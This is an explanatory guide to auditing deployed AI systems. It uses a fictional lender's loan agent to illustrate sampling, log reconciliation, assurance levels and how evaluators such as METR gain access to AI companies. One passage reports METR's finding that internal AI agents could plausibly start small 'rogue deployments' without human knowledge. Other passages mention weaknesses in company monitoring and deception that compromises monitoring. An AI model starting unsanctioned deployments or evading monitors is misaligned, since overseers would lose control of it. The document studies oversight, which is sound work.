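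| Governance | Who may change the definition of "borderline", and who can stop the agent? | Slowly, because companies seldom change who has authority over what | Whether the technical controls work |

Gomez and colleagues base these rates on judgement, not measurement, and a particular company's rates may differ. The lender's staff could change the definition of "borderline" several times on a settings screen without changing the model.

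An audit at a single level can be falsely reassuring. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it left known security flaws unpatched and attackers used them. An auditor who looked only at governance could have found the paperwork in order. Gomez and colleagues consider auditing at all three levels the most durable approach, because auditors at one level can notice a failure at another, but it also costs the most.

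Most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. That may be often enough for the lender's governance, but a finding about the model could be out of date within weeks if the supplier replaces it. The lender could instead audit the model after each replacement and have software check the hold every day. If an unexpected problem arises, auditors can do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, though its findings are less certain than a full audit's. Automated checks also need to be checked, because if the software that audits the hold reads the same faulty score field as the hold, neither will detect the fault.

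An internal auditor's access determines what they can assess. Policies and system documents are enough to assess the hold's design effectiveness, but assessing its operating effectiveness also requires interviews, incident records and usually the logs. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor who can't get such evidence should offer only limited assurance and explain how its absence affects the conclusion.

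Internal auditors lose independence if they check their own work. If the engineer who wrote the lender's hold rule moved to internal audit, somebody else should audit the hold for the next year or two. Companies can also bring in outside specialists under an internal head of audit. Gomez and colleagues think this arrangement best balances independence, expertise and security. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

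Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance by itself. That objection is fair when the audience is the public. But the lender's board already has authority over the company and mainly wants to know what managers haven't told it.

### Certifiers and the agent standard AIUC-1

A certification body checks an organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, including what auditors must know about the technology. The general rules also forbid a certifier from consulting for a client on the management system it certifies, so the firm that wrote the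 lender's AI procedures couldn't certify them.

These rules make certificates from different bodies more comparable, but they don't change what the certificates cover. The certifier would check that the lender has a procedure for approving changes to the hold and that staff follow it, but it wouldn't normally measure how many refusals are wrong.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents themselves. The AI Underwriting Company, which also works on insurance for agents, developed it to cover security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability and effects on society. Certification involves technical tests of the agent and a review of documents, and the certified company must have the tests repeated while the certificate is valid. A buyer choosing a finished loan agent learns more from this certificate than from one for the vendor's management system.

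The insurance connection could strengthen or weaken independence. An insurer that pays for an agent's mistakes has reason to want strict tests, but a business that earns money from each new certificate or policy has reason to want more agents to pass. A buyer should therefore ask who ran the tests, who paid for them and who bears the losses. Like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an AIUC-1 certificate gives no presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

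### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to use if it specifies how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
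| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Use of several model versions through a programming interface, some internal documents, a few interviews | Glaring gaps, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the models' internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across the company | Negligence, and test results that the company picked because they were favourable | Problems outside the samples, secret systems, sophisticated fraud |
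| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to models and training data, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, and large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Checks on the hardware, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of |

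In practice, AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ most in whose evidence the auditor relies on. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and bases the conclusions mainly on direct evidence. If the lender told an AAL-1 auditor that its log covered every application, the auditor might record this as the lender's statement. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the log with the loan database and find that the brokers' applications were missing.

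Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and think the most advanced companies should soon move up to AAL-2. They suggest the most advanced companies might include any that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best available. They don't recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone yet because the methods aren't ready. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. They think AAL-4 could eventually be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

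The paper estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but describes these figures as very uncertain. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in more auditing. Even so, a buyer could use the paper's cost estimates and its list of what each level misses to decide against paying for the next level.

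The scheme also addresses what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part of a system and draws a conclusion about the whole. An assessor who tested the lender's model on old applications and then declared the loan agent safe would make this mistake, because the agent also depends on its tools, its settings and the hold. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to specify its conditions, such as the model version, and to expire when those conditions change. A finding that the lender's hold works would then expire when the lender replaced its model in March 2028.

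### What AI companies let METR see and publish

METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, assessed several leading developers in 2026. No law gave it access, so each company negotiated what METR could see and how much it could publish.

| Assessment | What METR saw | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Their most capable internal models, the models' full written reasoning, and non-public information on how the companies used and monitored them | Each company could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without explanation, but none could veto the report |
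| Part of Anthropic's August risk report, published in October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it |
| The pace of AI research at Anthropic, published in November | Internal data and staff, over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether this affected the findings |

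In the four-company assessment, METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them hard to stop. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but were not asked to approve it.

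METR acknowledges that these terms let any company leave before approving the use of its information, and that METR would not have announced it. It says it mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, partly because it needs good relations with them. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell from the report how a company that expected a bad result would have behaved, since such a company could have left.

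Reviewers with weak editorial rights can still publish critical reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic had the right to veto their whole review but made no redactions, and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR objected, among other things, to a staff survey with too small a sample. These cases are evidence of how Anthropic used its rights in 2026, but not of what it or another company would do with a more damaging finding.

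On 15 October Anthropic announced greater access for evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

The November assessment shows what such access can add and how little of it may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times.

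METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't rework METR's estimate. This matters more than usual because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

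Private access revealed a difference that readers of the public report could not have found. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

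On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and criticises the terms. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It can sample saved versions of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can change its searches as it learns more. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, which METR proposed in October. Earlier exercises, listed on METR's *Updates* page, found weaknesses in the internal monitoring of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

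This access is much better than transcripts the company chose, but it covers only one training run, so METR could not conclude from it that OpenAI's other runs were free of the same problems. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The lender could adopt similar terms with its own assessor. If a reviewer then mentioned pressure to confirm loan refusals, the assessor would either find evidence for the claim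 or disclose that it couldn't establish it.

The four organisations also differ in whom they serve. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve model training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit.

### What regulators can demand

A regulator can audit a model without the company's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 let it demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can ask for access to the model through a programming interface, or for its source code. A provider that refuses access or gives false information risks a fine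 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

How far these powers cover a developer's work before release is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service. If this exclusion is read broadly, the Commission can't investigate an internal test of an unreleased model, even if the model breaks into another company's computers during the test.

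There are two good arguments for reading the exclusion more narrowly. The first is that it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that reaches real computers is acting in the real world. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. A test that was meant to stay in a simulation but reached real computers through a misconfiguration doesn't fit that definition well. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires providers of these most powerful models to address systemic risks that stem from their development, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The EU's Court of Justice would have to settle the matter.

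The Commission's powers over general-purpose models would cover the invented lender's supplier, but not the lender. A national authority, normally the financial supervisor for banks and similar firms, would enforce the high-risk rules against the lender. Those rules don't apply before December 2027, and the agent may remain exempt after that as an older system. The data protection authority can already audit the lender under the GDPR and demand any personal data and information it needs for its task, which would include the event log.

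A regulator may lack the expertise to use its legal powers. For example, it may be entitled to a million log entries but have nobody who can search them. Regulators can hire help, and METR already provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. But if the same few experts also assess companies by invitation, their need for good relations with those companies may influence their work for the regulator.

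### Weighing secrecy against verification

Companies have sound reasons to keep some evidence private. A detailed account of how a safeguard works can help someone get around it, and anyone could misuse a stolen model. Each auditor with a copy is another target for thieves. In a security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and tried in May to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

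But secrecy can hide weak reasoning as well as dangerous details. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor needs settled criteria, and there is no agreed method yet for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. If experts see the evidence in private and publish only their judgement, other researchers can't criticise the method or develop it into a standard.

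Her argument is strongest for questions of this kind. An accountant can check a confidential ledger and publish one sentence because readers know what the accountant did. METR's estimate of the pace of research at Anthropic depends on choices that other experts might make differently, so readers lose much more when they see the conclusion without most of the evidence. Her argument is weaker for a question such as whether a person approved each held refusal, because the test is simple and an auditor can describe it in full without revealing any applicant's data.

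Many conflicts over access also have practical solutions. Auditors can work on the company's premises and equipment, so that no copy leaves the building. A few team members can read the most sensitive material under stricter terms. Brundage and colleagues want boards, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report even when the public gets a redacted one. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

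None of this helps unless someone independent judges whether the secrecy is justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, notes that Anthropic relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A developer that withholds information to avoid helping competitors may be protecting the public, its profits, or both. A regulator that read the unredacted text would be better placed to judge than the developer or an assessor that relies on the developer to invite it back.

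Dependence on fees raises a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues insist that an auditor's pay must not depend on the result, but add that an auditor may still soften a finding to win the next contract. In other fields, rules often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. METR relies on donations instead of fees, but it still depends on being given access. The lender's assessor is more likely to depend on fees, so the lender's board, not the manager of the loan agent, should choose the assessor and set the fee in advance.

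### What each auditor could conclude about the loan agent

Suppose all four kinds of auditor examine the invented lender in late 2026.

| Auditor | A conclusion the evidence could support | What it would not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit, with the log, the loan database and the review desk's records | "From July to September, a person decided all 3,000 held refusals before the letters went out" | That the reviewers decided correctly |
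| Certification body, under ISO/IEC 42001 | "The lender's AI management system meets the standard, within the scope of this certificate" | That the agent refuses the right people |
| Independent assessor, with October's log and review records | "The records support the published figure of 28 reversals among 1,000 held refusals" | That the lender supplied every relevant record |
| Data protection authority | "The lender did, or did not, breach this duty under the GDPR" | That the agent meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which don't yet apply |

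The assessor could reach a stronger conclusion with direct access to the loan database, because it could choose the cases itself and look for refusals missing from the log. If the lender denied access, the assessor should report that next to the figure of 28. An AIUC-1 certificate would be evidence of how the tested version of the agent behaved in that standard's tests, but the lender could not apply it to a new model without further testing.

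The lender's auditors also can't learn much about the agent from assessments of its supplier. METR might find that the underlying model is unlikely to sabotage its developer, but the same model could still count only half of a self-employed applicant's income.

All four would have to exclude the first half of the year from any conclusion about how the agent reached its decisions, because the lender made no records of this during those months. Even the data protection authority can't order the lender to hand over records that don't exist.

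## Testing whether an added control works

An auditor can test a control added to a running system in eight steps. The table shows these steps applied to the fictional lender's hold on borderline refusals.

| Step | At the invented lender |
|---|---|
| 1. State the control's purpose | Write down which refusals a person must decide, and by when |
| 2. Check the design | Ask whether the hold would achieve this if it ran exactly as described |
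| 3. Walk one case through | Follow one borderline refusal from the application form to the letter |
| 4. Compare the log with an independent count | Match the logged decisions to the letters sent |
| 5. Sample cases | Read a random selection of held refusals |
| 6. Repeat the control's decision | Apply the rule again to every logged refusal |
| 7. Submit harmless test cases | Send invented applications through every route |
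| 8. Check failures and interruptions | Find out which letters went out while the hold was down |

This order saves work because, if the hold couldn't achieve its purpose even when running perfectly, the auditor has a finding before reading any cases. The auditor does the count before drawing the sample because a log that leaves cases out can't provide a fair one.

Most of these methods come from financial auditing. *AS 2201*, from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, is the standard for auditing companies' controls over financial reporting. It doesn't apply to loan refusals, but its tests carry over well because software that holds a refusal works much like software that holds a payment. An audit of the lender's hold could follow ISAE 3000 (*Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards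 Board's general standard for checking anything other than past financial information.

### Purpose and design

If the lender described the hold's purpose as making refusals fairer, an auditor couldn't test whether it worked. The IAASB requires an auditor's criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The criterion "A person decides every refusal scoring 57 to 59 before the letter goes out" is easy to understand, and two auditors would apply it the same way. It may not be complete, because some doubtful refusals have other scores.

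*Assurance Engagements on Controls*, a standard from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), distinguishes overall objectives from specific ones. The lender's overall objective might be to protect applicants from wrongful refusal in doubtful cases, and its specific objective would be the sentence about scores. Auditors assess whether a control's design meets its objectives and whether the control operates as designed.

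A hold can therefore operate perfectly and still be poorly designed. For example, it lets through a doubtful refusal that the agent mistakenly scored 31, and no sample of held cases would reveal this. The PCAOB also counts a missing control as a design deficiency, and the lender's control was missing from January to June.

If the lender never wrote down the hold's purpose, it should do so before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise it could fit the purpose to whatever the hold turned out to do.

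### One case from form to letter

In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's final records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At the lender, the auditor could choose an application that scored 58 and was refused on 14 October. The form, credit report, score, hold, reviewer's decision and letter should all have the same application number, and their times should be in the right order.

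The PCAOB also expects auditors to question staff at each important point, and to ask about more than the case being examined. An auditor may learn more by asking a reviewer what happens when the queue is full, or whether any applications arrive another way, than from the case itself.

A single case can be better evidence about software than about a person, who may have handled one refusal carefully and rushed the next. The AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material*, which accompanies the Australian version of an international standard on service companies' controls, accepts that checking an automated control's design and installation may also provide evidence that it operated. The auditor must then also assess other controls, such as those over changes to the program. This reasoning suits the lender's hold, which only compares numbers, but not a control that uses a language model,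 whose answers can vary.

In later years, the PCAOB lets auditors rely on their earlier test of a fully automated control if they verify that it hasn't changed and that the company's controls over its programs remain effective. The lender's auditor should also check whether the model has changed, because a new one may score applicants differently even if the hold's code stays the same. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cryptographic check that the deployed model is the one the company tested. The lender can't run this check on a supplier's model, but it can fingerprint its own code and settings and compare the model versions in its log.

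### Comparing the log with an independent count

Suppose the lender has now connected its brokers' applications to the log. The log contains 49,500 decisions for October, but the firm that prints and posts the lender's letters billed it for 50,000 decision letters, one for each application. The printer's count is independent because the printer doesn't use the log.

The auditor should get the count directly from the printer, since the lender could alter a file before passing it on. In the US, PCAOB amendments in the Federal Register (2024) address this risk by specifying how auditors must evaluate outside information that a company gives them in electronic form.

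The auditor then matches application numbers and finds 500 letters with no log entry. The printer received all 500 between two and four in the morning. The engineers trace the letters to an old program that collects applications with too many attachments to process during the day. It sends these applications to the model overnight, then passes the decisions straight to the loan database and the printer. Nobody listed this route when the lender built the log.

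The overnight batch also bypasses the hold, because the hold works at the tool interface. The auditor finds 40 refusals that scored 57 to 59 in the old program's own output files. The rule held 1,000 refusals in October, so its coverage was 1,000 of 1,040, or 96.2%. Based on the log alone, coverage would have appeared to be 100%. Self-employed applicants may well send more attachments than others, so the applicants the hold misses could be those whose income the agent misreads.

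Random sampling from the log could not find the 500 missing cases. The AUASB defines sampling as a selection in which every item in the population has a chance of being chosen, and these cases had no chance because they were not in the log. The auditor could read all 49,500 entries without learning that anything was missing.

Sampling letters would be better than sampling log entries. The letters missing from the log are 1% of all letters, so a random sample of 59 letters would have about a 45% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 299 about a 95% chance. Comparing the full list of letters with the full log would find all 500. Auditors need to trace log entries to letters to check that the logged events happened, and letters to log entries to check that the log is complete.

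Comparing totals isn't enough, because another 500 duplicate entries in the log would have made both totals 50,000. A difference can also have a harmless cause, such as a decision made on 31 October whose letter the printer received on 1 November.

When two sources conflict, the IAASB requires the auditor to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict and to consider its effect on the rest of the audit. Any conclusion based only on the log covers only 99% of October's decisions. The lender should match the two lists itself each month, which would give the auditor another control to test.

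### How many cases to sample

Software can check some facts in every logged case, such as whether the reviewer's decision came before the letter. Auditors can reserve sampling for checks that take a person's time, such as whether the documents on the reviewer's screen belonged to the right applicant.

If the control fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases include no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in the log search. The auditor wants a sample large enough that a control with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

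(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For a failure rate of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases. For 1%, the result is 298.1, so the auditor needs 299.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the control failed at least 5% of the time, a sample of 59 cases would reveal a failure at least 95% of the time. Finding no failures in 59 cases therefore supports a failure rate below 5%, but it doesn't prove that the control never fails. The AUASB calls the chosen limit, here 5%, the tolerable rate of deviation. The auditor should set it before sampling and consider what it means for applicants. At the lender, where 1,000 refusals are held each month, a 5% failure rate would affect 50 people a month.

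The table applies only if the auditor finds no failures. To rule out a 5% failure rate with one failure, the auditor needs 93 cases. An auditor who finds one failure in 59 cases can't read another 34 and apply the limit for 93, because the control could then pass either with no failures in the first 59 or with one in all 93. A control that fails 5% of the time would pass about 7.5% of such audits instead of less than 5%.

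The calculation is also valid only if every relevant case has an equal chance of selection, which the overnight batch prevented, and if the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor notices only 80% of failures, a true failure rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the sample must grow from 59 to 74 cases.

The formula also treats each case as separate evidence, but software failures often come in clusters. Suppose a fault puts the wrong documents on reviewers' screens all day, on 5% of days. If the auditor draws 59 cases at random from the whole half-year, the calculation still works, and the chance of missing the fault is about 5%. If the auditor saves time by taking all 59 from one day, they pass or fail together, so they count as one observation and the chance of missing the fault is 95%. Taking the cases from three randomly chosen days would reduce it only to about 86%.

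Even a proper random sample can miss a short, complete breakdown. If the fault affected every case on just one of the 184 days from July to December, a random sample of 59 cases would miss it nearly three times in four. The overall failure rate would be only about 0.5%, well within a 5% limit, but reviewers that day would have had the wrong documents for every applicant. The auditor can reduce this risk by sampling separately from each route and software version and checking the days when something changed.

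Accounting firms often use much smaller samples for controls that run less often. According to Wolf & Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, auditors typically check two to four months of a monthly control over a year. If the lender skipped its monthly matching of letters and log entries in three of 12 months, a random sample of four months would miss all three about a quarter of the time, and a sample of two would miss them more than half the time. With only 12 occurrences, it makes more sense to check them all, as the AUASB suggests for controls that a company applies infrequently.

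### Repeating the control's decision

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by the strength of the evidence they usually give. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control. Asking staff is never enough by itself to conclude that a control is effective.

To repeat the hold's decisions, the auditor writes a new version of the rule from the lender's written definition, because copying the lender's code would also copy its mistakes. The auditor then runs the new version on every logged refusal, and the cases it holds should match those the lender held. For example, suppose an update made the agent give scores with decimals. If the lender's code holds only scores from 57 to 59, it would miss an application that scored 59.4, which is still below the pass mark of 60. An auditor who had written "at least 57 and below 60" would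 find the mismatch.

To repeat a reviewer's decision, a second loan officer should decide the same case without seeing the first officer's answer. If the two disagree, one of them may be wrong, or the case may be close. This test complements planted errors, which measure how many wrong refusals reviewers catch.

An auditor who can't do the technical work may hire a specialist but remains responsible for the conclusion. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate the specialist's competence and objectivity, so the engineer who built the hold would be a poor choice. The IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on outside experts. The changes apply to audits of this kind that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so they would apply to one that the lender commissions in January.

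### Harmless test cases

The log contains only situations that have already occurred. Test cases let the auditor try others, including values at the rule's limits. Nobody can choose the score the model produces, so the engineers would insert fixed scores after the model has run.

| Test application | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refusal with a score of 56 | The letter goes out |
| Refusal with a score of 57 | The rule holds it |
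| Refusal with a score of 59.4 | The rule holds it |
| Approval with a score of 60 | The letter goes out |
| Refusal with no score | The rule holds it |
| Refusal with a score of 58, through the overnight batch | The rule holds it |

The last test would have failed in October. The test applicants should be fictional, and their addresses should belong to the auditor. As with planted errors, the lender must block any real effects and list the test cases separately. Testing a copy of the system is safer, but the copy may lack the forgotten routes that the auditor most needs to find, so the auditor should send at least a few cases through the live system.

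Test cases are most useful for controls that rarely act. If no manager used the lender's stop function between July and December, the absence of trouble doesn't prove that it works. The PCAOB requires auditors to test a control directly instead of inferring from a lack of errors that it is effective. For controls that leave no record, the AUASB suggests testing at various times during the period, since nobody can check them afterwards.

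DeBardeleben recommends presenting a deployed system with a risky change to see whether the monitor catches it. The auditor could try to narrow the lender's definition of "borderline" from an ordinary staff account. The system should reject the change and alert someone. He also wants agents not to act when a policy is ambiguous, and operators to be able to undo a wrong change under stress. The lender could test operators' ability to undo a change by having them restore the correct definition on its busiest day.

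Staff may learn to expect the same tests. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary theirs from year to year, partly to make them unpredictable.

### When the control failed or was switched off

The auditor should list every outage, software release, settings change and manual override since 1 July, then check what the lender sent during each. If the rule engine was down for four hours on 12 October, the printer should have received no refusals in that time, because the lender's policy is to hold them during an outage. Any refusals it received would show that the hold failed open.

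When engineers undo a bad release, they can accidentally remove an added control. If they restore a version of the software from before the hold was added, the hold disappears. The agent appears to work normally again, and people may not notice the missing hold until the next release. To check for this, the auditor can look for dates with a normal number of refusals but no held cases.

Evidence may be lost before the audit. Gomez and colleagues give a sample finding in which a company's routine deletion removed incident data before anyone investigated. When the audit begins, or preferably when the lender first plans it, the auditor should therefore ask the lender to preserve outage records.

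The lender also needs records of who can switch off the hold, who did so and why. One override during an emergency may be reasonable, but if a manager switches the hold off every Friday to clear the queue, the hold isn't working as described, even if reviewers handle every held case well.

### Controls that start partway through the year

Under AS 2201, an auditor giving an opinion on controls at the end of the year can rely on a new control, without testing the one it replaced, if the new control achieves its objective and has run long enough to test. But an auditor who wants to rely on controls throughout the year, to reduce other checks of the accounts, needs evidence that they worked for that whole period, including any that the company has since replaced.

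An auditor of the lender could therefore judge the hold at 31 December but could not rely on it for a refusal in March. The hold didn't replace an older control, so there is none to test for the first half of the year.

The PCAOB doesn't specify how long a new control must run, but under the AUASB text, a report on how controls operated over a period ordinarily covers at least six months. An auditor can report on a shorter period after a major change to the controls if it isn't practicable to wait or to cover both the old and new arrangements. The lender's hold, which started on 1 July, just reaches six months by the end of December.

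Software buyers often meet this question in SOC 2 reports, which examine a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The lender might receive one from its model supplier, or commission one if it ran the loan agent for other banks. *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2*, from the accounting firm Kahn Litwin, explains that a Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of controls on a specific date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), adds that a Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results.

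Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* says a company may have good reason to choose a Type 1 report, such as needing to start afresh after a merger or other event that materially changed its controls. The firm advises readers to ask why the company chose a Type 1 report and whether a Type 2 will follow. Readers of a Type 2 report should check its dates, because a report on July to December is no evidence about March. SOC 2 reports go only to readers who know enough about the system, so a refused applicant would be unlikely to see one.

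Under ISAE 3000, the auditor and the client agree on the terms of the engagement at the start. XRB's *SAE 3150*, New Zealand's standard for audits of controls, distinguishes a conclusion as at a specified date from one covering a whole period. When the conclusion is for a specified date, the auditor can also confirm that the company has installed the control as designed.

| Report on the lender's hold | What it could conclude |
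|---|---|
| Opinion at 31 December, on the model of AS 2201 | Whether the hold was effective at the end of the year |
| SOC 2 Type 1 at 31 July | Whether the hold had a suitable design on that date |
| SOC 2 Type 2, July to December | Whether the hold had a suitable design and operated effectively for six months |
| ISAE 3000 report on the whole of 2026 | Whether the hold met the stated criteria in each part of the year |

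The lender may commission an audit of only July to December, as long as it doesn't present the result as covering all of 2026. If it has already commissioned an audit of the full year, it can't drop the first half just because the result will look bad. The IAASB forbids auditors to accept a change to an audit's terms without reasonable justification, and even if the change is justified, they can't disregard evidence they already have.

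### Wording the finding

Suppose the auditor examines the whole of 2026 and the other five months from July match October. The rule held 6,000 borderline refusals, and another 240 went out through the overnight batch. The auditor could write:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2026, the lender did not hold borderline refusals for review. It stored no scores, so we could not determine how many such refusals it sent. From 1 July to 31 December, the rule held 6,000 refusals, and a person decided each one before the letter went out. Another 240 refusals with scores of 57 to 59 went out without review, through an overnight route that bypassed the rule and the log. We did not assess whether reviewers made the right decisions.

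Shorter versions can mislead readers in several ways.

| Wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "The lender's human review was effective in 2026." | The hold didn't exist for half the year |
| "Since July, a person has decided every borderline refusal." | It leaves out the 240 |
| "The hold covered 96% of borderline refusals in 2026." | The figure applies only from July. If the first half had as many borderline refusals, the figure for the year would be 48% |
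| "We found no wrongful refusals before July." | The auditor had no records that could reveal them |

For the first half of the year, the auditor reports the hold's absence as a failure to meet the criterion, and the number of borderline refusals as unknown because the evidence doesn't exist. Under ISAE 3000, a known and material failure leads to a qualified conclusion, which is favourable "except for" a stated problem, or to an adverse one. If evidence that could matter is missing, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion or no conclusion.

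A single conclusion on the hold for 2026 would probably have to be adverse, since the control was missing for six months. The IAASB allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject. If the auditor reports on each half-year separately, the conclusion for July to December could be favourable except for the overnight batch. The lender's board would learn much more from separate conclusions than from one adverse conclusion on the whole year.

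The 240 cases are 3.8% of the borderline refusals from July onwards, so an auditor with a 5% limit might leave them out. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working every time. But these failures share one cause and affect one recognisable group of applicants, so they would continue until somebody fixed the route. The AUASB recommends reporting every test that found deviations, with any known causes, even when the overall conclusion is favourable.

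How strongly the auditor words the conclusion must also depend on how much testing was done. After a full set of tests, the auditor can state a positive conclusion, such as "the hold operated effectively, except for the overnight batch". After a more limited audit, ISAE 3000 calls for a weaker conclusion that reports only whether anything came to the auditor's attention that suggests a material problem. An auditor who had only interviewed staff and walked one case through might honestly report that nothing had, even though comparing the letters with the log would have revealed signs of a problem.

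If the lender connects the overnight batch to the hold on 15 January 2027, the finding for 2026 stays the same. The lender may describe the repair in its response, but under AS 2201 an auditor gives no opinion on management's statements about corrections made after the audited date. The auditor would have to test the repaired route in a later audit, once the route had handled enough applications.

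## Telling designed-in controls from retrofitted ones

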